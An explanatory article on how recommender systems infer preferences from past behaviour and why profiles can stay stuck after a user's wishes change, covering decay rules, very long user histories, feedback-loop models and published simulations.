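# Path dependence in recommender and personalisation systems, and inferred preferences that outlast a user's wishes

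## What does a system infer from a person's past choices?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a very large set. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as familiar examples, and online shops and music services also use recommenders. Most recommenders choose items based on what the person did in the past, which works less well once the person has changed. Christoph Trattner gives an example in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026). A woman whose friend is being tested for a serious illness might spend two weeks reading all she can about it, watching explainer videos and opening headlines about new treatments. When the results are reassuring, both of them stop thinking about the illness. It may still keep appearing in her feed,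 because her activity from those two weeks looks like that of someone who wants articles about it.

The recommender in this story worked as its designers intended. It treated behaviour as evidence of what a person wants, and for a fortnight that evidence was good. Other behaviour is poor evidence from the start. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, points out that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons. Some behaviour also happens only because the recommender showed the person an item.

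### One turn of the cycle

The app first logs what the illness reader does. TikTok (2023) lists comments and follows among the interactions it treats as signs of preference. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, put more weight on passive signals. They write that other social networks start by having new users choose whom to follow, whereas TikTok's main feed draws inferences from signals such as how long people watch particular videos. So the log for our reader holds articles opened, seconds spent and videos finished, but nothing about the friend.

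The system uses the log to compute a profile, which is everything it stores or has learned about one person and uses to choose for that person. The profile is often a vector, a list of numbers that have no plain meaning individually, but it can also be a list of topics. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system running on Instagram and Facebook in which a language model processes a selection of a person's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words. A separate step then searches the same person's history for events that support each proposed interest. Meta chose to require at least three supporting events for each interest it displays, a number that two weeks of anxious reading would easily produce.

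Next the system selects and ranks items. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), the platform usually starts by removing items that break its rules, then uses a lightweight computation to narrow the remainder (sometimes billions of items) to a pool of candidates. Each candidate then gets a numeric score for the value of showing it to this person in this context. X bases its ranking on predicted probabilities of engagement, which a neural network calculates from the person's history of likes, replies and shares, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The institute describes the whole process as recommending the items that best serve the platform's goals, so "value" need not mean value to the person. A high score for an illness article is a forecast that the reader will open it, which may be correct even if she would rather not see it.

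The app shows the top items, the user reacts to them or scrolls past, and the app logs the response. The company periodically retrains its model on the enlarged log, and the cycle repeats. This is usually called a feedback loop. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides it into three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's results to users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) defines the loop by its two halves: people's choices determine the data that trains the recommender, and the recommender's output influences their next choices.

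Chen and colleagues stress that such data is observational and not experimental, since people can respond only to what they have had the chance to see. Suppose our reader opened thirty articles about the illness and two about gardening. That could reflect her interests. It could also reflect a feed that offered her sixty articles about the illness and only two about gardening, in which case she opened half of the illness articles and both of the gardening ones. Missing clicks are just as hard to interpret, because the record looks the same whether she ignored an item or never saw it.

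### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate statement to the system, such as a star rating, a tap on "not interested" or a written instruction. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as a click, a purchase or time spent watching. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025), a review of how researchers have framed the recommendation problem, concludes that in most cases users provide implicit feedback.

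A rating carries more information than a record of implicit feedback, such as a purchase. Castells and Jannach (2023) note in *Recommender Systems*, a primer on the field, that a rating can run from one star to five, while implicit feedback is usually recorded as a 1 or not at all. A person can give one star to a book they hated, but if the shop records only purchases, that book is entered as a 1, the same as a book they loved.

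Either sort of feedback can feed *collaborative filtering*, which predicts one person's preferences from those of other people. GroupLens, an influential news recommender from 1994, automatically looked for a user's like-minded "neighbors" and recommended what they had rated highly. Castells and Jannach illustrate the task with a small table of ratings. The first user has rated three items, and the system must predict their ratings for items 4 and 5. The second user gave the same scores as the first to the two items both had rated, and gave item 5 five stars. The fifth user also agreed with the first on every item both had rated, but gave item 4 only two stars. A method that relies on the closest neighbours will therefore recommend item 5 and not item 4, without any information about what the items are.

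The system learns a function *f*(*u*, *i*) that assigns a number to each pair of a user *u* and an item *i*, and it recommends the item with the highest number. This basic form has no term for time, so a rating from eight years ago counts as much as one from last night unless the designers add something like decay, which gives older behaviour less weight. Castells and Jannach describe an extended version, *f*(*u*, *i*, *c*), in which *c* stands for the context, so that a restaurant with a good terrace can score well in summer and badly in winter. But a context term helps only if the system can observe the context, which is harder for a friend's test results than for the season.

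Recommender systems rely on past behaviour mostly because people rarely state what they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. The survey brings in thousands of answers a day, but Meta still calls such feedback "extremely sparse". Its online test of the model built from those answers covered more than 10 million users. The system therefore has to infer nearly everything about nearly all users from their behaviour, and the survey answers mainly serve to train the model to interpret that behaviour.

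The other reason is that most tastes last. A person who has listened to jazz for ten years will very likely want to hear some next week. Content-based methods recommend items similar to those a person liked before. Castells and Jannach state the premise behind these methods explicitly, writing that tastes "tend to persist over time". Collaborative filtering relies on a similar premise, that people who have agreed so far will go on agreeing. Both premises are assumptions, not findings, but a recommender that dropped them would have to treat every returning visitor as new, which few people would want.

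### Behaviour, inferred preference and current wish

Behaviour, inferred preferences and current wishes are easy to confuse. *Behaviour* is what the person did. An *inferred preference* is the system's estimate, based on behaviour, of what the person wants. The *current wish* is what the person wants now, whether or not they have told the system. In Trattner's example, the behaviour is two weeks of reading, the inferred preference is an interest in the illness, and the current wish is to hear no more about it.

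Meta has published two measurements of how closely its systems' inferences match what people report about themselves. On Reels, 48.3% of the videos that the company's earlier rules of thumb identified as matching a person's interests were a match according to the viewer's survey answers. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. Agreement was much higher in the review by Guo and colleagues, in which 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests that the system displayed to them and called about 88.5% of these accurate.

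The figures are compatible because they measure different things. A system can infer that someone likes cooking more easily than it can infer that they want to watch a particular cooking video, with its music and presenter. The interests in the review had also passed several filters before anyone saw them. Both sets of figures come from the company whose product they describe, and neither measures how long an inferred preference lasts after the wish behind it has gone.

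When an inferred preference does not match the current wish, or matches it for a worrying reason, one of three things has usually happened.

A *stale* preference was once accurate but no longer is, as when a recommender still shows a couple wedding venues a year after their wedding. Designers know about this fault. *ClawRec* (2026) grades user profiles on a five-point scale, and its scoring guide gives full marks on timing only to a profile that presents current needs as current and tones down cooling interests, older needs and finished one-off tasks.

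A *misread* preference is one that the system inferred wrongly from the start. The person did act, but the action reflected either no preference or a different one. For example, a man buys one fishing rod as a present, and the shop offers him tackle for months.

An *induced* preference is a real preference that a person has because of what the system showed them. For example, someone with no interest in chess keeps getting chess clips, and after a month looks forward to them. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their description of the loop, where recommendations update people's interests as well as their behaviour. It is debatable whether an induced preference is a fault, since plenty of people are glad to have discovered chess, but the system has not simply found out what the person wanted. The term *non-original preference* covers both misread and induced preferences, since neither started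 with the person.

Guo and colleagues recorded why users rejected an interest in their review, which partly shows how common each case is. Of the rejections, 41% were for content the person had viewed without being interested in it, 29% for a transient interest, 21% for something of no personal interest, and the rest for other reasons. Per hundred displayed interests, roughly seven look misread and three look stale. This probably understates staleness in general, since the system builds its profiles from recent activity and lets inferred interests expire once the behaviour supporting them fades. A transient interest is also not quite the same as a stale one, as it may never have amounted to a preference worth storing. The review could not have detected induced preferences, because someone like the new chess enthusiast will agree that "chess" accurately describes her interests.

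The illness reader's case looks like a stale preference, but if she opened half of those headlines out of dread, the system also partly misread her interest. The log would be the same either way. Giving less weight to older behaviour will eventually correct a stale preference, but it won't correct a recent misreading.

### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is *path dependent* when its later states depend on the order of earlier events and on chance events along the way, not only on present conditions. For example, two people with the same tastes might join a film service on the same evening, where one happens to click on a crime drama and the other on a comedy. If their home pages still differ a year later because of that click, the service's recommendations are path dependent. *Lock-in* is path dependence so strong that the recommendations do not adjust, or adjust only with great difficulty,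 after the person's wishes have changed.

Both ideas come from the economics of technology. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the survival of the typewriter keyboard to accidents of the 1870s and to the typists who then trained on it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how chance early adoptions can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best one. The analogy with recommenders is loose. QWERTY persisted because a great many typists and employers would all have had to switch, and retraining was expensive. A profile belongs to one person and sits on the servers of one company, which could delete it at any time. Where lock-in occurs in a feed, the user does most of the work of escaping it, by searching for new material and dismissing the old until the system adjusts.

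Path dependence can be harmless. Our two film viewers, for example, may be equally happy with their different home pages. In *Path Dependence*, David (2005) distinguishes path dependence from the special case in which a market gets stuck in an inefficient outcome. Similarly, according to a FindLaw reference entry, everyone is "locked in" to eating and breathing, but economists use the term only for being stuck with something worse or shut out of something better.

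For the same reason, a profile is not locked in if it stays the same because the person's tastes have not changed. A home page full of jazz suits someone who has listened to jazz for ten years and still likes it. Not every delay is lock-in either. If the illness articles thin out after our reader has scrolled past them for a few days, her feed was only slow to adjust.

A listener who tired of jazz two years ago might still play it because the service recommends little else. His log may look exactly like that of someone who still enjoys jazz. To tell the two apart, someone has to ask them, or change what an account does and measure whether the recommendations change in response.

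## How much of the past does a recommender keep?

A feed adapts to a change of taste only as fast as new behaviour outweighs old behaviour in the user's profile, and platforms store a lot of old behaviour. One user's history can contain tens of thousands of records, according to *USDB* (2026), which describes a storage system at ByteDance, the company behind the Chinese video app Douyin.

An old click can affect today's recommendations in two ways. The system may look it up in the person's history when they open the app. Engineers may also have used it, along with everyone else's clicks, to train the ranking model. *OneTrans* (2025), for instance, trained its ranking models on a year and a half of production data. A designer can shorten either the personal history or the training data without changing the other.

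### One change of taste under four rules

Suppose a person has made 1,000 choices, all of topic A, and from now on chooses only topic B. Assume the profile is each topic's share of the total weight.

The simplest rule is to count all behaviour equally, as a recommender with no term for time does. If a user has made 1,000 choices, none of them B, and then chooses only B, B's share of the profile after *n* new choices is *n*/(1,000 + *n*). B reaches half the profile only after 1,000 new choices, which takes fifty days at twenty choices a day.

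A *sliding window* counts only the most recent behaviour. If the window holds 200 choices, B makes up half of it after 100 choices and A is gone after 200. The cut-off is crude, because a choice keeps its full weight until it leaves the window and then has none.

Exponential decay reduces the weight of older choices gradually, with no cut-off. Each new choice moves the profile a fixed fraction of the way towards that choice. If the fraction is 5%, the older contents keep 95% of their weight each time. If a profile starts entirely on topic A and the user then makes *n* choices of topic B, A holds 0.95^*n* of the profile and B holds 1 − 0.95^*n*. B's share is 48.7% after 13 choices and 51.2% after 14.

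Designers can also combine a long-term profile with a short-term one. The last row of the table shows the average of the equal-weight profile and the 5% profile.

| Rule | B's share after 14 choices | After 100 | After 1,000 | B reaches half at choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1% | 9% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Window of 200 | 7% | 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 5% decay | 51% | 99% | nearly 100% | 14 |
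| Average of equal weights and 5% decay | 26% | 54% | 75% | 57 |

A brief interest can dominate a profile that forgets quickly. If the woman who read about her friend's illness opened thirty such articles in a row, they would fill 79% of a 5% profile, but under 3% of an equally weighted profile that already held 1,000 other choices. The 5% profile would also drop the illness soonest once she moved on. All of these figures assume that she, or the person switching to B, can easily find the new topic, which is harder while the feed still offers mostly the old one.

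The right speed for updating a profile depends on how fast tastes change. *Where To Next?* (Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues, 2021) fitted a decaying profile to the listening of 10,000 Spotify users in the UK from early 2016 to mid-2020, with the listening sorted into 4,430 genres. The rate that fitted best, averaged over listeners, moved the profile 36% of the way towards each new quarter's listening. At that rate, a listener who switched genres completely would have 59% of the profile on the new genres after two quarters. On average, listeners drifted steadily away from what they had played in early 2016. But the model applies the same rate to everyone, including people whose tastes change suddenly or not at all.

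### The case against forgetting

The best-known argument against decay comes from the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's predictions of customers' star ratings by 10%. Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2010) uses the contest's data, more than 100 million dated ratings that about 480,000 customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren tried various rates of exponential decay. Accuracy improved as he made the decay gentler, and it was best with none. Customers' tastes changed over those years, but many old preferences lasted, and old ratings also helped the model learn which films go together. The average customer had rated only 208 films, so giving old ratings less weight lost scarce evidence along with the noise.

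His alternative was to keep every rating and model how the customer changed. The model predicts customer *u*'s rating of film *i* on day *t* as

μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i · p_u(t)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_i(t) is how far the film stood above or below that average around day *t*, and b_u(t) is how generous the customer was on that day. The last term measures how well the film's traits, q_i, match the customer's tastes, p_u(t). Koren then split the customer's generosity into three parts:

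b_u(t) = b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_(u,t)

The first part, b_u, never changes. The second is a slow drift. Its direction and size are set by α_u, and dev_u(t) grows with the time between day *t* and the average date of the customer's ratings. The third, b_(u,t), applies to a single day. Each number in the taste vector p_u(t) has the same three parts.

The one-day part mattered a good deal. A customer's ratings on a single day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of mood or because someone else in the household is using the account. If a man rates eight films unusually high one Sunday, the term for that Sunday accounts for the excess, and the estimate of his lasting tastes barely changes. The model sets the one-day terms to zero when predicting ratings for future days, so they help only indirectly, by removing one-day effects from the data used to estimate everything else.

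Koren measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is roughly how many stars a typical prediction is off by. With 200 numbers in each taste vector, adding the time terms lowered the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. In a second model, which predicts a rating from the customer's ratings of related films, the error fell from 0.9002 to 0.8885. Both gains are a little over 1%, which was a lot by the standards of the contest. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514, and the winning team took almost three years to reach 0.8554. Koren's methods played a central part in that result. These figures are old, and they measure how accurately a model predicts star ratings rather than how well it chooses what to show in a feed.

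In Koren's second model, the influence of an old rating on a new prediction fades exponentially, at a rate the model learns separately for each customer. But he did not reduce the weight of old ratings in training. If someone gave two films the same high rating in the same week, that is evidence that the films are related, even if it happened long ago and the person has since lost interest in both.

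Recommenders on news sites need to forget much more. Verachtert (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics in Online Recommender Systems*, tested seven algorithms on news and retail data to find the training window that worked best for each. On one news site the best windows ran from one hour to nine, while on data from a cosmetics shop, five of the seven algorithms did best with more than two months. In a live test on the news site's list of popular articles, shortening the window from three hours to one raised the click rate by 7%. However, each window applied to all users' data at once, and news articles go out of date within hours whoever is reading, so these results are strong evidence of how quickly articles go stale but only weak evidence of how quickly readers' interests do.

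### Very long histories

In 2025 and 2026, large platforms published several papers on systems that keep a person's history as an ordered list of actions and use a neural network to learn how much each action matters, instead of applying a fixed rate of forgetting. In a common design, called *attention*, the network weights each past action by its relevance to a candidate video, then combines the actions using those weights. If the candidate is a recipe video, a cooking video from last year can count for more than a football clip from this morning.

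No single share for topic B describes such a profile. When the candidate is about topic A, the 1,000 old choices of A may be the most relevant ones in the list, however many choices of B came afterwards. A network that takes the order of events into account could learn either that a long run of B usually means the person has lost interest in A or that people tend to come back to A, depending on what most people in the training data did.

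*SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that uses up to 100,000 past actions per user and serves all of Douyin's traffic. A frequent user can accumulate that many actions in a year. Douyin's 2025 system used 10,000, and Meta's ULTRA-HSTU used 16,384. SequenceO1's short-term branch compares each candidate item directly with the user's latest 10,000 actions, and its long-term branch compares the item with a summary of the whole list, compressed to about a thousand vectors.

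In a month-long live comparison, time spent on Douyin rose by 1.50%, finished videos rose by 2.33%, and dislikes fell by 6.98%. The comparison group's ranker already used the latest 10,000 actions and a condensed version of the older ones, so the gains come from using old behaviour better, not from using it for the first time. The fall in dislikes is some evidence against the worry that a longer memory makes a feed staler. But it is an average, so it could hide worse results for a minority whose tastes had changed.

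Kuaishou, a rival video app, has tested how much is lost by keeping only recent behaviour. *ECHO* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a selector reduces a user's 100,000 actions to 10,000, and a ranker then uses the 100 most relevant to each candidate. Of the actions the selector kept, 46% were older than the user's latest 10,000, rising to 75% for users with the longest histories. The team also trained a model on full histories and recorded which 100 past actions it weighted most heavily for each candidate. Keeping only the latest 10,000 actions preserved 58% of these, not much more than the 49% preserved by a random choice, while the selector preserved almost all of them. "Relevant" here means useful for predicting what the user will do in the app, which is not quite the same as what the user wants. The gains in live use were small, with time spent over seven days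 rising by 0.24% in the main app and 0.37% in its lighter version, again compared with a system that already used long histories.

Shopping platforms also use long histories. In *User Long-Term Multi-Interest Retrieval Model for Recommendation* (2025), a method that uses them raised clicks by 5.54% and orders by 11.01% over three weeks in a mini-app on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The method ran as an additional source of candidates, so part of the gain may have come simply from having one more source. The platform in *LongRetriever* (2025) holds more than 20,000 interactions for the average user, but each training example contains only 50, filtered to match the category of the candidate product. Tencent's system in *TGR* (2026) uses 1,000 actions, though its accuracy also improved as the engineers lengthened the history from 500 to 2,000.

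Engineers in this field tend to see forgetting as the fault to fix. *Memento* (2026), a paper on Meta's advertising recommendations, describes a "forgetting problem" in which recent data dominates training and biases profiles towards recent patterns. The evidence supports this view for predicting behaviour, but all of it comes from the companies themselves, and none of these papers reports results separately for people who have recently changed what they want.

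### Measuring stability and plasticity

In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose a way to test how a recommender responds to change. *Stability* is its ability to retain old patterns when engineers retrain it, and *plasticity* is its ability to learn new ones. Since nobody knows when real tastes changed in a dataset, they create a change artificially. They split the data into an earlier and a later half, pick half of the items in the later period at random, and give those items new labels so that a model treats them as new.

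They then train two models with the same algorithm. The old model learns only from the earlier period, and the retrained model learns from both. The test asks each model to predict choices that the researchers held back from each period:

Stability = 1 − (old model's score on the earlier period − retrained model's score on the earlier period)

Plasticity = retrained model's score on the later period − old model's score on the later period

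If retraining costs nothing on the old patterns, stability is 1. If it helps, stability rises above 1.

Lavoura and colleagues tried this on five-star book reviews from 1,488 Goodreads users, with 2013 as the earlier period and 2014 as the later one. They held back one book per user for each year, and a model scored a hit if that book appeared among its top 20 recommendations.

| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
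|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (finds similar users) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorisation (learns a vector for each user and book) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| Neural matrix factorisation | 1.008 | 0.276 |

The nearest-neighbour method was the most stable and the slowest to adapt, while matrix factorisation was the least stable and the fastest to adapt. There may be a trade-off between stability and speed of adaptation, but Lavoura and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested three algorithms on one dataset, found only small differences in stability, and suspect that their artificial change had less effect than they intended.

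The test also provides less evidence about stale preferences than its name might suggest. Relabelling a book does not alter what any reader wants, so high plasticity shows that a model can pick up new items, not that it can drop old interests. A model that still predicts someone's 2013 reading gets full credit for stability even if that person's interests have since changed. Lavoura and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance depends on the domain, and suggest that news may favour plasticity while books and music may favour stability.

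### Why offline tests can miss a stale profile

Most published comparisons of recommenders are *offline*, meaning that researchers hide part of a log, train a model on the rest, and count how often it predicts the hidden part. In many of these tests, researchers take little account of when actions happened. A common version hides each person's last action and trains on everything else. If one person's last click was in March and another's was in June, the model that predicts the March click has already learned from events in April and May. Verachtert avoids this leak by training only on data from before the test period.

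Public datasets make old preferences even harder to study because their user histories are short, sometimes too short to contain much old behaviour. *GEMs* (2026) reports an average history of about 8 actions in a widely used set of Amazon reviews and around 500 for most histories in a Taobao set, whereas histories on large platforms often exceed 100,000.

Even when a long log is properly split by date, an average score can hide poor predictions for users whose tastes have changed. Suppose 5 out of 100 users have recently changed their tastes. A model that gives more weight to old behaviour predicts 40% of the next choices of the other 95 users, but only 10% for the 5 who changed. A model that gives it less weight predicts 38% for the 95 and 30% for the 5. The first model scores higher overall, at 38.5% against 37.6%, although it does far worse for the users whose profiles are stale.

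Offline tests, which score a model against the log, can also miss the fault. They give no credit for suggesting an item that the person would have liked but never saw, and they count a prediction of more jazz as correct for the listener who has tired of jazz but still plays it.

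## How can an early choice keep steering later ones?

The listener who still plays jazz after tiring of it gives his music service new evidence every day that he likes it. Decay, which gives older evidence less weight, doesn't help because this evidence is recent. Its age matters less than how much of it reflects his own taste and how much reflects the service's earlier suggestions. The simplest example of an early choice steering later ones is a game with coloured balls, in which nobody has any tastes.

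### An urn with no preferences

A Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process.

If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The expected share of red then stays at 2/3, however many draws follow. To see why, suppose the urn holds *r* red balls out of *n*. The next draw adds a red ball with probability *r*/*n*, so the expected number of red balls is *r* + *r*/*n*. Dividing that by the new total, *n* + 1, gives *r*/*n* again.

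In any single game, the share of red balls wanders for a while and then settles, possibly anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first draw is red, the chance that this share settles below some value *s* is *s*². Red therefore has a 1/4 chance of ending with less than half and a 3/4 chance of ending in the majority. This advantage comes entirely from the first draw, and black would have had it if the first ball had been black.

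Early draws count for more than later ones. The first moves red's share by 17 percentage points, while the hundredth, with 101 balls already in the urn, moves it by less than one. A visitor who arrived after ten thousand draws and saw red come up 80% of the time, day after day, would reasonably but wrongly conclude that someone had built the urn to favour red. An engineer looking at a user's long, steady history of watching crime dramas could make the same mistake.

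The urn models a recommender that counts all behaviour equally and a user who picks at random from what it offers. Real users have tastes, and many recommenders give older behaviour less weight, so a more realistic model should include both.

### A profile that partly feeds itself

The small model below is a made-up illustration, not a result from the literature. There are two topics, A and B, and *x* is A's share of the profile. Each choice moves the profile a fraction *a* of the way towards the chosen topic, as exponential decay does. The person's real taste, *q*, is how often they would choose A if both topics were equally easy to find. Their actual choices depend partly on this taste and partly on the feed, which offers A and B in the same proportions as the profile:

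chance of choosing A = (1 − *e*)*x* + *eq*

When *e* is 1, the person ignores the feed and follows their own taste. When *e* is 0, they take whatever the feed offers.

On average, one choice changes *x* by *a* times the difference between the chance of choosing A and *x* itself. That difference works out as *e*(*q* − *x*). The expected gap between the profile and the person's taste after one choice is therefore

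(*x* − *q*) − *ae*(*x* − *q*) = (1 − *ae*)(*x* − *q*)

and every further choice shrinks the expected gap by the same factor, 1 − *ae*. With *a* at 0.05, which is the 5% decay of the earlier table, the results are as follows.

| Weight of real taste (*e*) | Choices needed to halve the expected gap | Expected gap left after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 37% |
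| 0.05 | 277 | 78% |
| 0 | never | 100% |

Suppose a person's profile is entirely A, their taste has switched entirely to B, and they make twenty choices a day. If they ignore the feed, the gap between profile and taste halves within a day. If they follow the feed four times out of five, halving the gap takes three and a half days, and if they follow it nineteen times out of twenty, it takes two weeks.

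The third row also shows why forgetting is a weak remedy. After 100 choices under 5% decay, behaviour from before the change makes up only 0.6% of the profile, yet the expected gap is still 37% of its original size. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from choices the person made after the change, from a feed that still favoured A.

Faster forgetting helps somewhat as long as *e* is above zero, but it makes the profile less steady. Doubling the decay from 5% to 10% cuts the halving time in the third row from 69 choices to 35. For someone whose real taste is an even split between A and B, A's share of the profile typically strays about 17 percentage points from half under 5% decay and about 23 points under 10%. If the same person ignored the feed, it would stray only 8 points under 5% decay. Following the feed makes a profile slower to correct and more erratic, because a chance run of A's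 leads to more A's.

When *e* is 0, the person's taste has no influence, and the profile moves at random until it reaches 0 or 1. Suppose *x* is 0.9. The next choice is A with probability 0.9, which raises *x* by 0.5 percentage points, or B with probability 0.1, which lowers it by 4.5. The expected change is zero, but every choice still moves the profile. It can stop only at 0 or 1, where the feed offers only one topic. A profile that starts at 0.7 therefore ends entirely on A with probability 0.7 and entirely on B with probability 0.3.

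The Pólya urn usually avoids this outcome because it keeps every ball. Each new ball is a smaller part of the total than the one before, so the share settles somewhere between the extremes. Under decay, a new choice always counts for the same fraction of the profile, so chance keeps moving the profile until one topic has disappeared. With 5% decay, this takes weeks rather than years, and *x*(1 − *x*), a measure of how mixed the profile is, halves on average about every 277 choices. So in a loop that generates all of its own new data, giving old data less weight makes the outcome more extreme.

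So far the feed has offered topics in proportion to the profile, but rankings often favour the leading topic more strongly. Suppose the feed shows only the topic with the larger share. The person wants only B, follows their own taste one time in five, and starts with a profile that is all A. They choose A four times out of five, so the profile falls to about 80% A and stays near there. Bringing A below half would then take ten choices of B in a row, or a longer run made up mostly of B's, and each choice has only a one in five chance of being B. A proportional feed adjusts slowly in this example, but a feed that shows only the leading topic hardly adjusts at all, which is lock-in. To escape reliably, the person would have to follow their own taste more than half the time.

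### When clicks change the interest itself

The person's real taste stays fixed in that model. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2019) assume instead, in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, that a user's real interest in an item changes whenever the system shows it. They represent interest as a number with no upper or lower limit. In the basic case, a click raises it slightly, ignoring the item lowers it slightly, and higher interest makes the next click more likely. They call interest *degenerate* when it moves without limit away from its starting value, towards obsession or aversion.

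They prove that if the system keeps showing the same item for ever, interest degenerates under weak conditions. Interest must have some chance of rising whenever it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling whenever it is below that level. If a technical condition about continuity also holds, interest will at some point move beyond any given limit. It will go to an extreme and stay there if, in addition, single steps have a limited size and interest far from the middle moves outwards on average by at least some fixed amount.

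The team then simulated one user with 100 items, showing five at a time for 5,000 rounds. They compared several recommenders, including one with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests, two that learned from clicks, and one that chose at random. All except the random one soon narrowed the user's strongest interests to five items. The recommender with perfect knowledge did this faster than the two learning from clicks, because it always showed the user's current favourites and so reinforced them. Random recommendations also drove interests towards extremes, but much more slowly.

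A fixed catalogue makes degeneration hard to avoid in the long run, because at least one item must be recommended infinitely often. When the catalogue grew at a constant rate, interests stopped degenerating under the random recommender and under the two that learned from clicks, which also tried out items they had little data on. Interests still degenerated under the recommender with perfect knowledge.

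All of this depends on interest reinforcing itself. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues consider a rule in which the next level of interest is (1 + *k*) times the current level plus a constant *b*. If *k* is positive, interest grows exponentially. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest returns to a steady level of −*b*/*k* no matter how often the system shows the item. For example, if *k* is −0.5 and *b* is 1, an interest that starts at 10 falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. Boredom might work like this, as when a person binges on chess clips and then wants fewer of them.

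Whether a feedback loop runs away depends on the sign of a quantity that the study did not measure. According to the study, real interests are hidden, and any practical test would need a good proxy for them. The study also treats items as independent, so a growing interest in chess takes no time away from cooking. In real life, people's time is limited, and a new hobby often displaces an old one.

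### Retraining on influenced choices

A feedback loop can distort behaviour even if people's interests don't change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated users whose tastes stay fixed. "Algorithmic confounding" means that the data mixes people's preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations. Each of the 100 users picks one item per round, never the same one twice, and ten new items arrive every round.

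The simulated users can foresee, on average, 98% of the enjoyment they would get from an item. But an item's position in the list also affects their choice, because the simulation multiplies the appeal of the item in position *n* by *n*^−0.8. An item in tenth position therefore has to look more than six times as appealing as the item in first position before a user will choose it.

Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one, which ranks items by how much the user would really enjoy them. The ordinary ones were based respectively on general popularity, item descriptions, friends' choices and matrix factorisation. The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their chosen items overlapped. They then subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations. A positive result means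 two people behave more alike than their tastes justify.

When the system trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they did under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. When it retrained every round on all the data so far, all four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did. This gap grew with each cycle, without a matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost enjoyment were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

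The contrast between training once and training repeatedly is good evidence, within the simulation, that the damage comes from learning on influenced choices and not merely from making recommendations. However, the study measures how similar users become to each other. Two users might grow more alike because the system keeps returning both to their old choices, which would be lock-in, or because it shows both the current hits, which would not. Tastes also never change in the simulation, so it can't show what happens when someone changes their mind.

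### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

The simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, from February 2026, start from the real histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The researchers set up eight recommenders using the first six months of data. For the next 24 months, simulated users bought or listened as often as the real ones had, and the researchers retrained each recommender every month.

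The researchers also fixed how often simulated users followed the recommender, at 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of choices. When users followed it, they picked from its top 20 items. Otherwise they picked from a list in which 40% of items were popular with everyone, 40% were ones the user had often chosen before, and 20% were unfamiliar.

The paradox in the title is that recommenders sometimes seem to widen what each person consumes while making the whole population converge on fewer items. Comparing users at the end of the two years gives some support for this. On Last.fm, users who followed recommendations more often had more varied listening, and several of the recommenders had a milder effect of the same kind on Amazon. But when the researchers followed users over time, individual variety fell month after month, however often users followed the recommender. They conclude that the feedback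 loop gradually narrows what people consume, and that a single comparison at the end does not show this.

However, variety also fell at a setting of 0%, where users never took a recommendation, so something other than the recommender must explain at least that much of the decline. One possible cause is how the simulated users choose for themselves. Past favourites make up 40% of the list, so a user's history works rather like an urn even without a recommender.

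The measure itself may also contribute. It applies the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to the number of times a person has consumed each item in their history. In a short history most items have a count of one or two, but over two years favourites can build up higher counts. The index could therefore rise somewhat even if the person's habits stayed the same.

After the first simulated year, the recommenders trained on only the original data and the latest twelve months of behaviour, and the narrowing continued. This is only weak evidence that discarding older behaviour does not stop a feedback loop, because the original data was never dropped and the narrowing also occurred among users who took no recommendations.

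The effects on the population are easier to attribute to the recommenders, because they changed with how often users followed recommendations. With one of the eight recommenders on Amazon, the Gini coefficient for purchases across all items rose from 0.71 when users ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they followed only recommendations. Three of the eight more than doubled the average overlap between users' purchases. On Last.fm, the same recommenders increased overlap by at most about 15%, probably because listeners had far more artists to choose from.

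### Boredom, search and life outside the app

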